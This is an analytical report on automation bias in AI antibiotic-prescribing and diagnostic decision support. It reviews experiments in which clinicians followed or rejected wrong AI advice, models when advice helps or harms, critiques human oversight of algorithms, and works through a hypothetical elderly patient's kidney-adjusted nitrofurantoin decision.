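Clinicians rejected wrong advice in some cases but followed advice readily in this one. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account from the research network behind the study, points to the culture of caution that participants described in interviews. A physician who switches against advice and then sees the patient deteriorate will have to explain that decision, while another day of intravenous treatment is unlikely to bring any complaint. The agreement between the two programs may also have made the advice more persuasive, so the AI alone may not account for the shift. In the vignettes with wrong AI advice, clinicians also had the national decision aid, and they may have found it easy to reject the AI's advice because the aid gave them a better answer.

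The direction of the shift matters because hospitals want to switch patients sooner. A program that mainly leads clinicians to wait could prolong the treatment it was meant to shorten. Wrong advice to wait is also hard to detect afterwards, since a patient who could have taken tablets will usually recover on the drip too.

In this vignette, the advice matched what the treating team had done, so the study counts the shift as a move towards the correct answer. But if that team was too cautious, the answer treated as correct was too cautious as well. *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* describes an earlier model from the same group, whose predictions matched what physicians had done for the first two days of treatment. After that, the model classified more patients as suitable for switching than physicians had switched, and by day 4 its more lenient version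 classified almost all of them as suitable based on clinical measurements. Some of these patients had risks that the model could not take into account, while others may have stayed on the drip too long.

Clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, or at about 23 of 252 opportunities if each clinician received advice on six cases. Just over half the clinicians opened an explanation at least once, and most of those who did probably looked only once. Those who rejected wrong advice must therefore have relied mainly on the patient's data and the decision aid. Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. Clinicians may not notice when software nudges them towards caution, so their own reports are a weak guide to its influence.

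The evidence is too thin to support CAMO-Net's conclusion that the study challenges concerns about over-reliance. If 5 of the 21 clinicians without advice chose wrongly on a vignette, 13 of the 21 with wrong advice would have had to choose wrongly for the difference to be statistically significant, using the kind of test that fits the published figures. An increase from 5 to 12 would not have been significant, even though the advice would have misled a third of the group. The finding that clinicians could ignore wrong advice is credible, but the study was too small to show how often they follow it.

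The participants were also well equipped to notice mistakes. A third were infectious disease specialists, whereas Arkstone markets its reports to clinics and nursing homes that have no such specialists.

Vignettes may overestimate how often physicians catch an error. The 12 cases took about half an hour, which is too short for a clinician to come to trust a program that has been right for months. Participants also know that researchers are studying their decisions, many will suspect that some of the advice is wrong, and no other patients are waiting. But vignettes may also underestimate how often physicians catch an error, because a physician on a ward can examine the patient or call a colleague. Evidence from actual treatment is not very reassuring. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm,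 in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

### Missed warnings in electronic prescribing

Lyell and colleagues had found much stronger automation bias eight years earlier. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients in a simulated ordering system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts in three cases, correctly flagged the unsafe medicine in three, and failed to flag it in the other three, where it also gave a false alarm about a safe medicine. The students could consult a drug reference throughout. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

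| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe prescription | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts were very useful. But students given faulty alerts missed 28.7 percentage points more of the unsafe prescriptions than students given no alerts. The increase was statistically significant for short, interrupted and long cases. The instruction to double-check evidently did not protect most of these students.

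Missing alerts may not explain the whole increase in missed prescriptions. Each list contained only one real error, and the false alarm appeared in the same list. A student who had dealt with the false alarm may have stopped looking because she thought she had found the problem. The students were also inexperienced, and the software was wrong in half of the cases where it was switched on, far more often than "occasionally".

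Even so, the experiment tested whether students could find a problem that nobody had pointed out. The Imperial study did not test this, because its clinicians were shown a recommendation that they could disagree with. A physician reading an antibiotic report is probably also better at rejecting a bad first choice than at noticing that the report omits an interaction or an untreated organism.

### Wrong advice about diagnosis

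Another early experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong advice. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure. According to Physician's Weekly, they diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with or without explanations.

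*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. Both changes were statistically significant. On these figures, if a model behaved like the biased one for more than about 28% of patients and like the standard one for the rest, clinicians would on average be less accurate with it than without it.

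The explanations showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, but they did not prevent the harm. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* cites low bone density in patients over 80 as an example. Unlike the Imperial clinicians, who rarely opened the explanations, these participants saw them and still made mistakes.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a more recent trial, which was designed to measure automation bias with ChatGPT-4o. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians were given error-free recommendations, while the other half were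 given recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that blinded reviewers gave physicians who received error-free advice an average score of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3–19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0–26.6).

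These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, physicians with wrong advice scored only about 62% for the leading diagnosis on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from automation bias and how much from the help that correct advice gave the other group. It is possible, though unlikely, that these physicians would have scored 62% without AI, in which case the wrong advice did not lower their accuracy.

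A follow-up trial suggests that at least part of the harm is avoidable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians who used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six recommendations. Physicians scored 7.6 points higher (1.4–13.9) when a traffic-light rating showed how far to trust each recommendation.

### Physicians who adapted poor advice

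Most of these experiments treat advice as something a physician either follows or rejects. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied responses between these two. The group's earlier study of 24 clinicians had found that many took part of the advice and changed the rest. In the new study, 228 US critical care physicians decided on fluids and vasopressors for four to six difficult cases, choosing from 14–16 treatments. Five experts had rated every treatment in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

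The AI did badly on these cases. A physician who always followed its single recommendation would have made the optimal choice only 31.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 28.8–34.5%). Physicians made the optimal choice in 47.1% of decisions without advice (42.1–53.1%) and in 56.3% with the recommendation. They clearly did better than the advice, but whether the advice helped them is less certain, because the difference from unaided decisions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (odds ratio 1.69, 1.10–2.58; p = 0.077).

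Some physicians over-relied on the advice. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions with advice and 8.0% without it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. But when it was poor, they also seemed more likely to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluids with a different use of vasopressors (a rise from 25.5% to 38.8%, p = 0.09). In these cases, neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments less similar to the recommended one. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, which may be why poor advice sometimes led to a better decision.

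In this experiment, naming one treatment did not lead to the worst decisions, which is also relevant to the worry about putting one regimen first. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw only treatments to avoid (42.9% optimal; odds ratio 2.08, 1.39–3.12). Their advantage over those who saw two or three options to consider (47.9%) was not statistically significant.

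It is hard to say how far this applies to antibiotics. Doses of fluids and vasopressors can be adjusted, so a small change may be enough to correct a wrong recommendation. A physician can adjust the duration of an antibiotic just as easily, for example from 5 days to 7. But if the organism is fully resistant to the recommended drug, changing the duration will not help, and the physician has to reject the drug.

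### When wrong advice outweighs correct advice

A simple model shows when advice does more good than harm. Let p be the probability that the physician would choose correctly alone, and a the probability that the advice is correct. Let r be the probability that correct advice repairs a physician's error, and w the probability that wrong advice spoils a correct choice. If the physician's errors and the software's errors are independent, then

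final accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − p)ar

In the first term, the physician and the AI are both right. In the second, the physician is right and rejects the AI's wrong advice. In the third, the physician is wrong at first and fixes the error because of the AI's correct advice.

If a physician is right 80% of the time, the advice is right 90% of the time, r = 0.6 and w = 0.3, then the three terms are 0.72, 0.056 and 0.108, which add up to 0.884. The advice raises the physician's accuracy from 80% to 88.4%, but the advice alone would be right 90% of the time. This is a common result in practice. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

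In the table, p stays at 0.8 and r at 0.6 while the other two values vary. The last column, p(1 − w), shows how often the physician chooses the correct treatment after receiving wrong advice.

| Accuracy of advice (a) | Chance that wrong advice spoils a correct choice (w) | Final accuracy | Correct treatment despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.884 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.860 | 32% |
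| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.890 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.776 | 56% |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.680 | 32% |

In the last row, the physician would do much better without the software. In the third row, the developer improves the advice from 90% to 95% correct, and physicians respond by trusting it more. Final accuracy rises slightly, from 0.884 to 0.890, but the physician now corrects only 32% of the wrong recommendations instead of 56%. A hospital that tracked only overall results would see an improvement and might not notice that its physicians had become a weaker safeguard.

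Advice is worth having on average if the errors it repairs outnumber the ones it causes, which requires

a > pw ÷ [pw + (1 − p)r]

Suppose a physician chooses correctly 80% of the time without advice (p = 0.8), accepts correct advice in 60% of the cases she would have gotten wrong (r = 0.6), and accepts wrong advice in 30% of the cases she would have gotten right (w = 0.3). The advice must then be right at least 67% of the time to avoid lowering her accuracy. If w is 0.6, the minimum rises to 80%. For a specialist who is right 95% of the time, it is about 90% even with w = 0.3, because she makes few errors that the advice could correct. The same program could therefore help a physician in a nursing home but harm the patients of an infectious disease consultant.

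The results of Lyell and colleagues give rough estimates for unsafe prescriptions, with p about 0.51, r about 0.83 and w about 0.56. At these values, alerts that were correct more than 41% of the time would reduce the number of unsafe prescriptions that students missed. So strong automation bias does not necessarily make software harmful overall, especially if its users make many mistakes without it. This calculation leaves out the safe medicines that students withheld because of false alarms.

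The model also treats wrong advice as never helpful, but the sepsis experiment gives reason to doubt this. If s is the probability that wrong advice prompts a physician to correct their own error, the formula needs a fourth term, (1 − p)(1 − a)s. With the original values of p and a, the physician and the advice are both wrong in only 2% of cases, so this term has little effect. On the difficult sepsis cases, where p was about 0.47 and a about 0.32, both would be wrong in 36% of cases, and the term could matter a lot.

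Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because cases that are hard for physicians are often hard for software too. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients, it seemed to improve on the physicians' decisions overall, but it lost that advantage in patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Suppose p is 0.8 and a is 0.9, but the software errs only on patients the physician would also have treated wrongly. Final accuracy falls from 0.884 to 0.86, and the share of patients for whom both are wrong rises from 2% to 10%. If both make the same mistake, the physician will take the software's recommendation as confirmation.

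## What the physician must be able to do as final decision-maker

A physician who reads a OneChoice report has the formal authority to decline the recommendation without anyone else's agreement. This authority protects the patient only if the physician finds out that the recommendation is wrong and then acts on that knowledge, and she can fail at several points in that process.

Suppose the preferred drug is unsuitable because of the patient's kidneys. In this invented example, the chart holds a recent kidney result in 80% of such cases, and the physician looks at it in 60% of those. When she looks, she realises 80% of the time that the drug is unsuitable, and she then changes the order 90% of the time. She would catch 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.35, or about a third of these errors, although none of the four figures looks alarming. With complete freedom to override, she would change the order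 every time she realised the drug was unsuitable, but she would still catch only 38% of the errors. If she instead always looked at an available kidney result, she would catch 58%.

### From formal to effective authority

A physician can most easily correct errors that arise because the software lacks a fact she has. She can see that the patient is shivering, or remember that nitrofurantoin made the patient ill last year. She has no such advantage if she has only the report, as may happen when a clinic phones her about a patient she has never met.

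A physician checking AI recommendations is usually shorter of time than of information. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School who studies the oversight of algorithms, makes this point about human overseers in general in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), noting that they have tight schedules and many cases to review. Suppose a full check takes four minutes and catches half of the wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the physician spends 2 hours and 40 minutes for each error she catches. If one in 200 is wrong, she spends nearly 27 hours. A clinic therefore has to decide which checks are worth making every time.

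A physician needs less knowledge to judge advice than to produce it. A general practitioner who could not name a drug for ESBL-producing bacteria from memory may still know that nitrofurantoin does not treat a kidney infection. But to notice some errors, such as a drug combination that leaves one organism uncovered, a physician must know almost enough to choose the regimen herself.

Even when physicians are allowed to override a recommendation, doing so can be harder than accepting it. A junior doctor may have to explain to a consultant why she departed from a regimen labelled "Expert reviewed". A pre-filled order takes one click to accept and perhaps a minute to replace.

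Physicians also need to learn how their decisions turned out, and in urinary infections they often don't. Suppose 100 patients with simple bladder infections get the recommended drug, and it is inactive against the bacteria in 10 of them. If half of those 10 recover anyway, and half of the rest go to another clinic, the physician learns of only two or three of the 10. She could reasonably conclude that the advice is right about 97% of the time when the true figure is 90%.

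### What Arkstone tells physicians to confirm

Arkstone says that before prescribing, the physician should check that the diagnosis and specimen source are correct, review the complete laboratory result, and confirm allergies, organ function, pregnancy status, other medicines and relevant history. She should then decide whether the drug, dose, route and duration fit the patient. Arkstone's *Does OneChoice factor in a patient's medical history?* adds earlier cultures and previous treatment to the list. These checks make up a large part of an ordinary consultation, so a physician who does them all saves time mainly on choosing the drug.

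The list is necessary because the software works only with what the laboratory sends. According to Arkstone's *What happens if the lab does not send resistance genes, diagnosis codes*, the software cannot screen for allergies that nobody reported or account for resistance genes missing from the data. Missing gene data is different from a test that looked for the genes and found none, but a physician could easily confuse the two on the printed page.

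If the laboratory sends no diagnosis code, the software may use a "representative diagnosis" that commonly goes with the type of specimen. For urine, this would presumably be a urinary infection. A physician who is unsure whether her patient has one might then take the diagnosis on the report as support, when it may mean only that the sample was urine. Arkstone tells physicians to check the diagnosis, but few would guess that the software may have based it on the specimen type.

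A report may also not account for the patient's kidney function. Arkstone's *Does OneChoice adjust antibiotics for weight, kidney function, or liver function?* warns physicians not to assume that a report accounts for weight, kidney function or dialysis unless it shows them. An interactive tool, LiveFactor, lets the physician enter the missing values and see dosing advice for the drug. It does not change the prescription or save the values in the patient's record, so the next clinician may have to enter them again.

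### Checking Mary Johnson's report

Applied to the 2022 sample, Arkstone's list leaves most of the work to the physician:

| Item to confirm | What the sample report shows | What the physician still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "Possible simple UTI" | Pain on urinating, urgency, fever, flank pain, a catheter |
| Specimen | Urine, received the day after collection | Whether skin bacteria got into the cup |
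| Complete laboratory result | Five organisms and several resistance genes | Whether a culture with susceptibility testing is under way |
| Allergies | None reported | Whether anyone asked |
| Organ function | Doses for normal kidneys and liver | Weight and a recent creatinine result |
| Other medicines | An interaction with antacids | Her medication list |
| Other history | None | Earlier cultures, recent antibiotics, past reactions |

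The physician asks about symptoms first because the answer can make the rest of the check unnecessary. If Mary Johnson feels well and has no planned urological procedure, all four regimens on the page are wrong because she needs no treatment. In older patients the answer is often less clear. *Implementation of a Urinary Tract Infection Treatment Protocol to Improve Prescribing Practices* describes how the pharmacy department of a veterans' care home in Alabama, with about 107 beds, wrote a protocol to reduce treatment of patients who have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. The protocol directs staff to diagnose by clinical signs and not by laboratory results alone. Because many residents lack the usual symptoms, it also recommends a urinalysis and a culture for every patient. A physician therefore can't always tell whether an older patient has an infection by asking whether it hurts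 to urinate.

If Mary Johnson does have symptoms, the physician next has to decide which of the five organisms is causing them. *Escherichia coli* is the most likely cause, since it causes most urinary infections. *Klebsiella oxytoca* is also a recognised cause, and nitrofurantoin is generally less reliable against *Klebsiella* than against *E. coli*. Four of the organisms exceeded 100,000 cells per millilitre, so the counts do little to identify the cause. Finding five organisms in one sample also makes contamination more likely. If she is stable, a fresh, carefully collected sample could show which bacteria are still there, and a culture would show which drugs inhibit them. This would mean waiting one to three days, and she might have symptoms during that time.

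The report does not give Mary Johnson's kidney function. Physicians often estimate creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys remove a waste product from the blood, with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

With invented values of 60 kg for weight and 1.4 mg/dL for creatinine, the estimated creatinine clearance is 58 × 60 ÷ 100.8 × 0.85, or about 29 mL/min. Nitrofurantoin works in the urine, which it reaches through the kidneys. If the kidneys work poorly, less of the drug may reach the bacteria and more stays in the body.

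The US label for nitrofurantoin, reproduced on the prescribing-information site PrescriberPoint, lists a creatinine clearance below 60 mL/min as a contraindication. *AGS Beers Criteria 2023* (2023), the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that are often unsuitable for older people, sets a lower limit. It advises avoiding nitrofurantoin when clearance is below 30 mL/min, or for long-term suppression of infections, because the drug can damage the lungs, liver and nerves. The society rates this as a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The 2023 edition is still the latest full update, according to *Medications-Beers Criteria* (Firebaugh, 2026).

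British practice uses a different measure, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories usually print beside the creatinine result. *Risk of adverse outcomes following urinary tract infection in older people* reports that British practice usually limits nitrofurantoin to patients with an eGFR above 45. *Nitrofurantoin and glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency* reports that physicians can use the drug with caution at an eGFR of 30 to 44 to treat a simple lower urinary infection if they suspect or have proved multidrug resistance. The current CKD-EPI equation, which many US laboratories use, gives an eGFR of about 38 for the same invented creatinine of 1.4.

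| Guidance | If creatinine is 1.4 (clearance 29, eGFR 38) | If creatinine is 1.0 (clearance 41, eGFR 56) |
|---|---|---|
| US label | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |
| Beers Criteria | Avoid | Acceptable for a short course |
| British practice | Possible with caution, for resistant bacteria | Acceptable |

A physician who read Mary Johnson's printed eGFR of 38 as a creatinine clearance would conclude that she was safely above the Beers limit, but her clearance by the formula is just below it.

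The label's limit of 60 mL/min would exclude almost every woman like her. At 82 and 60 kg, she would need a creatinine below about 0.68 mg/dL to reach it, and many healthy women have higher values. The evidence for that limit is also weak. *Myth Busting in Infectious Diseases* traces it to studies from the 1950s and 1960s, which were small, mostly followed a single dose, and did not establish a link between clearance and cure. The product information for a related drug gave a limit of 40 in 1988. The Beers Criteria once used 60, according to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS). Later retrospective data, cited in *Nitrofurantoin treatment and prophylaxis for recurrent urinary tract infections in women*, support safe use above 30. The British cohort study of older people found no evidence for the British limit either, and linked nitrofurantoin to a lower risk of acute kidney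 injury than trimethoprim. There is less evidence below 30. For instance, *Nitrofurantoin for the treatment of uncomplicated urinary tract infection in female patients*, a Dutch study of drug levels, excluded women with a clearance of 30 or less.

A clearance of 29 mL/min is not meaningfully different from 31. If Mary Johnson weighed 62 kg instead of 60, the formula would put her above 30. But the report already lists single-dose fosfomycin for the same diagnosis. If her symptoms fit a simple bladder infection and there is no reason in her history to avoid fosfomycin, the physician has good reason to rank it first instead of debating a difference of 1 mL/min. If she could not take it, a short course of nitrofurantoin might still be defensible, with a culture to confirm that it works and a plan to call her after two days.

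Fever or flank pain would change the answer more, because neither nitrofurantoin nor single-dose fosfomycin suits a kidney infection. The physician would then need to consider the lower two alternatives, perhaps in hospital. Levofloxacin, meropenem and vancomycin all leave the body largely through the kidneys, so their usual doses would need adjusting. Each alternative also requires its own checks. If a culture showed that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would work despite the resistance genes, the physician would need to lower the dose for a clearance below 30 and be careful if Mary Johnson takes certain blood-pressure drugs, as the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Antimicrobial Agents Included in the American Geriatrics Society’s 2023 Updated Beer’s Criteria* notes.

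The report can differ from the drug label without being wrong. For nitrofurantoin, the label's course is seven days and the report's is five, but five days is now common guidance. A physician has to know which departures from the label matter, and the report does not help her identify them.

### The argument that human oversight fails

Green (2022) doubts that this kind of review can do what institutions rely on it to do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. The more demanding ones call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that overseers can override the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that requiring a human decision also does harm because it makes a faulty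 algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

Making the physician the final decision-maker also lets the agency and the vendor blame her when something goes wrong, even if she had little chance of noticing the problem. Arkstone's list of things to confirm is sound medical advice, but it can shift blame in the same way. If Mary Johnson's nerves were damaged because nobody calculated her clearance, the list would make that look like her physician's omission, whatever a court decided. The decision to print a dose for normal kidneys on an 82-year-old's report would get less attention.

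Green was writing about government, and medicine differs in ways that favour the physician. Physicians had a professional duty to choose the treatment long before the software existed. They can also gather more information. An official who reviews a risk score may have only the file the algorithm used, while a physician can examine the patient, order another test and reassess the patient later, but these advantages help only if the physician uses them.

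The experimental results are also less discouraging than Green's argument suggests. The Imperial clinicians and the critical care physicians often rejected or improved on wrong advice they were shown. But the students in the prescribing experiment did badly when the software left out a problem, which is the kind of error Mary Johnson's kidneys would cause.

Another reply is that imperfect review may still be better than the alternatives. Nobody is proposing to let OneChoice prescribe by itself, and a nursing home without the software would have the same physician with less help, not a specialist. This is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the physician's review makes the software safe. A hospital that accepts this argument should defend the software on its accuracy and treat the review as an added benefit.

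Green's proposal fits this distinction. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. A hospital could ask its antibiotic committee to do something similar. It might give its physicians 40 test reports containing wrong recommendations, mixed in with correct ones. If they caught 30 of the 40 errors, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59–87%. The test would not reproduce the conditions of a busy workday, but few hospitals could produce even that figure today.

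### Those who need the advice most can check it least

Arkstone's software probably does the most good in clinics and nursing homes without a specialist. The formula for final accuracy with advice shows the difficulty. Assume again that the advice is right 90% of the time and that its errors are independent of the physician's. Suppose a non-specialist would choose correctly in 60% of cases alone. When she would have been wrong, she accepts correct advice 80% of the time, and when she would have been right, she follows wrong advice 60% of the time. For a specialist, assume the three figures are 95%, 50% and 20%.

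| Physician | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | Correct treatment despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist | 60% | 85.2% | 24% |
| Specialist | 95% | 95.4% | 76% |

The non-specialist gains 25 percentage points, while the specialist gains almost nothing. But when the advice is wrong, the non-specialist gives the right treatment in only about a quarter of cases.

Some of the checks need no specialist knowledge, though. A nurse who sees Mary Johnson every day can tell better than any consultant whether she has become unwell, and anyone can look up a creatinine result and enter it in a calculator. Non-specialists can do these checks well if somebody tells them which ones matter for the recommended drug. They are much less able to judge whether nitrofurantoin will work against this *Klebsiella*, or whether *Enterococcus faecium* can be ignored.

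Arkstone employs physicians who will explain how the software reached a recommendation, but they cannot discuss a particular patient or advise on treatment. A clinic and its physicians need to get that help elsewhere, for example from a pharmacist or an antibiotic stewardship team at a nearby hospital.

### Changing how the physician decides

Having physicians decide before they see the AI's advice should weaken anchoring, as research described by Columbia University suggests. Writing a note first also seemed to make clinicians check a language model's reply more carefully. Neither result shows that deciding first leads to better antibiotic prescriptions, and a physician who doesn't know what to prescribe will resent having to guess.

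Before opening the report, the physician could record only the symptoms, the suspected site of infection and whether she would treat at all. This might work better than also asking her to choose a drug at that point. It takes perhaps 20 seconds per report, or 10 minutes a day for someone with 30 reports, and covers the decisions that the software is least able to make. Nobody seems to have tested this version on antibiotic reports.

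There is better evidence for requiring written reasons, but the trial on respiratory infections required physicians to justify prescribing an antibiotic, not rejecting advice. Requiring reasons only for overrides, which Green also discusses, makes it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. A fairer rule would require a short indication for every antibiotic ordered, whether or not the order follows the AI's recommendation. A physician about to accept nitrofurantoin for Mary Johnson would then have to type "no symptoms" next to the order, which might make the physician stop.

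Giving physicians more information helps in some circumstances. The reasons AntibioHelp gave for its recommendations reduced GPs' errors where the guideline had no explicit answer. But showing extra options had no clear benefit in the sepsis experiment, and explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by the biased diagnostic model. Traffic-light ratings raised diagnostic scores in the follow-up trial with ChatGPT, but such ratings depend on the software marking the right recommendations red.

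A plain notice of missing data would be easy to add and would take the physician little effort to use. The 2022 sample states in a footnote that it assumes normal kidney function. It could instead print "Kidney function not received: calculate clearance before using nitrofurantoin" beside the dose, which would take no longer to read and would tell the physician what to check. None of these experiments tested such a notice. Notices would lose their effect if every report carried six of them, so the developer would have to show only those that could change the regimen.

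### When the software gives no answer

Software can also withhold a recommendation. Arkstone says a report may indicate that treatment is not needed. OneChoice may produce no recommendation if the specimen source is missing, but it may substitute a typical diagnosis code if that code is missing. Sepsis ImmunoScore is stricter and produces no score until it has all its required inputs.

The benefit of withholding advice depends on whether the software is wrong more often in the withheld cases. Suppose 20 of 100 cases lack an important input, and the software is wrong in 6 of those 20 and in 4 of the other 80. Withholding advice in the 20 cases reduces the number of wrong recommendations from 10 to 4, but 14 patients lose a correct recommendation. If the 10 errors were instead spread evenly across all 100 cases, withholding advice in the same 20 would prevent only 2 errors, and 18 patients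 would lose a correct recommendation.

Physicians would probably dislike a tool that gives no answer in a fifth of cases, and those would be the hardest cases. In a nursing home, abstaining would leave the decision to the person least equipped to make it. Abstaining therefore makes most sense when the report also lists the missing fact or a person to call.

### A second reviewer

A pharmacist's review is useful because pharmacists routinely look up kidney function and drug interactions. If the physician catches 35% of the kidney-related errors, as in the first example, and a pharmacist independently catches half of the rest, together they catch about 68%. The gain is smaller if the pharmacist also starts from the first line of the report, or if neither has a recent creatinine result.

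The evidence for specialist involvement is indirect. In the study that Harrison and colleagues describe, faster molecular results helped only alongside a stewardship programme. At the Alabama care home, an infectious disease physician and a geriatrician, among others, advised the pharmacists who wrote the protocol, so their knowledge informed every prescription without a telephone call. This takes much less specialist time than reviewing each case, but a protocol cannot identify the patients who are exceptions to it.

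Reviewing a regimen takes staff time and can delay treatment. For septic shock, it is sensible to give the first dose before the review. For a stable patient with a bladder infection, a few hours' delay matters less, but a small clinic may have no pharmacist available that day.

### Training and audits

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. Most of Lyell and colleagues' students missed the unflagged errors despite being told to double-check, and the Pakistani physicians in the ChatGPT trial did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice despite having taken a course on AI. Neither experiment had an untrained comparison group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it was clearly not enough. Practice on reports with planted errors, with the answers shown immediately afterward, would at least give physicians the feedback that ordinary work lacks.

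An audit that covers only overrides misses over-reliance, which occurs when physicians accept wrong recommendations. Hospitals that audit decisions usually find overrides the easiest to study because the ordering system records them. Suppose physicians accept 900 of 1,000 recommendations, including 50 that are wrong, and override the other 100, replacing a correct recommendation with a worse one in 40 cases. An audit of overrides would find the 40 cases of under-reliance but none of the 50 cases of over-reliance. The hospital might then conclude that its physicians override too often and press them to agree more, which would worsen over-reliance, the larger problem.

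A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would include five or six wrong ones on average. Reviewers would need the chart, the later culture result and some record of symptoms, since a drug that matches the culture is still a mistake in a patient who needed no treatment. If each review took 15 minutes, the sample would take 25 hours of a specialist's time. Physicians may also see the audit as surveillance, and some will start accepting recommendations to avoid it unless the hospital reviews both accepted and rejected recommendations.

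### Loss of skill

All these measures assume that the physician can still judge an antibiotic regimen after years of reading recommendations. Green mentions only briefly that physicians may lose this skill, but the mechanism is plausible. Choosing a drug based on the organism, the site of infection and the patient's history takes practice. Physicians who always start from a recommended regimen get less of that practice, and new doctors may never learn to choose a drug themselves.

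Such a decline would be hard to see in a hospital's figures. In the earlier example, a physician who is right 80% of the time alone reached 88.4% with advice that is right 90% of the time. If her own accuracy later fell to 70% and nothing else changed, her accuracy with advice would be 84.1%, still above the 80% she had before the hospital bought the software. But she would give the right treatment in 49% of the cases where the advice was wrong, down from 56%. When the software was unavailable, she would be wrong in 30% of cases instead of 20%.

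A hospital could watch for this by giving physicians a few cases each year without AI advice and comparing their results over time. Physicians could also record a provisional choice before opening the AI report. This would provide similar data from everyday work and some practice in deciding unaided, which may be the only such practice for a physician who sees a complicated urinary infection once a month.

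## Effects on prescribing and on patients

Researchers can measure whether physicians agree with antibiotic software, whether they prescribe differently because of it, and whether their patients do better. Agreement is the easiest to measure and the least informative. The published studies of OneChoice cover agreement, opinions and speed, so the evidence on prescribing and survival comes from other systems.

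### Agreement with OneChoice in Lima

Two studies from Lima compared OneChoice's recommendations with physicians' choices in written cases based on real patients. One covered bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and the other urinary infections. Largely the same group ran both studies, including Arkstone's Ari Frenkel and staff of the laboratory that supplied the urinary cases.

| | Bacteraemia | Urinary infection |
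|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94 | 194 |
| Evaluations | 366 | 224 |
| Agreement with the first choice | 74.6% | 50.9% |
| Agreement among infectious disease specialists | 81.0% | 65.7% |
| Agreement among other physicians | 66.3% | 44.2% |
| Agreement under a looser rule | 96.1% (any of four options) | 62.5% (either of the physician's two choices matched either of the software's two) |
| Who judged the disagreements | Co-authors | Outside experts who did not know the source |
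| Disagreements in which the software's choice was better | 92.5% of 93 | 92.7% of 110 |

The agreement rate in the urinary study is lower partly because the study defined a match more strictly. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues counted a match only if the drug, dose, interval and duration were all the same. A physician who chose the recommended drug for seven days instead of five would have been counted as disagreeing with the software, so the 50.9% rate does not mean that half the physicians wanted a different drug. The definition in the bacteraemia study mentions the drug, dose and breadth of coverage but not the duration.

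The physicians in the urinary study had the culture and full susceptibility results, although the study's title refers to empirical therapy. The study therefore examined how they chose among drugs the laboratory had already tested, which is easier than choosing a first dose without results.

The two studies also differ in how they settled disagreements between the software and physicians. For bacteraemia, Gómez de la Torre and colleagues had two co-authors judge each case, and a third decided when those two differed. One of the two initial judges gives an Arkstone email address in the urinary study. The judges preferred the software's answer in 92.5% of the disagreements and accepted both answers in the rest.

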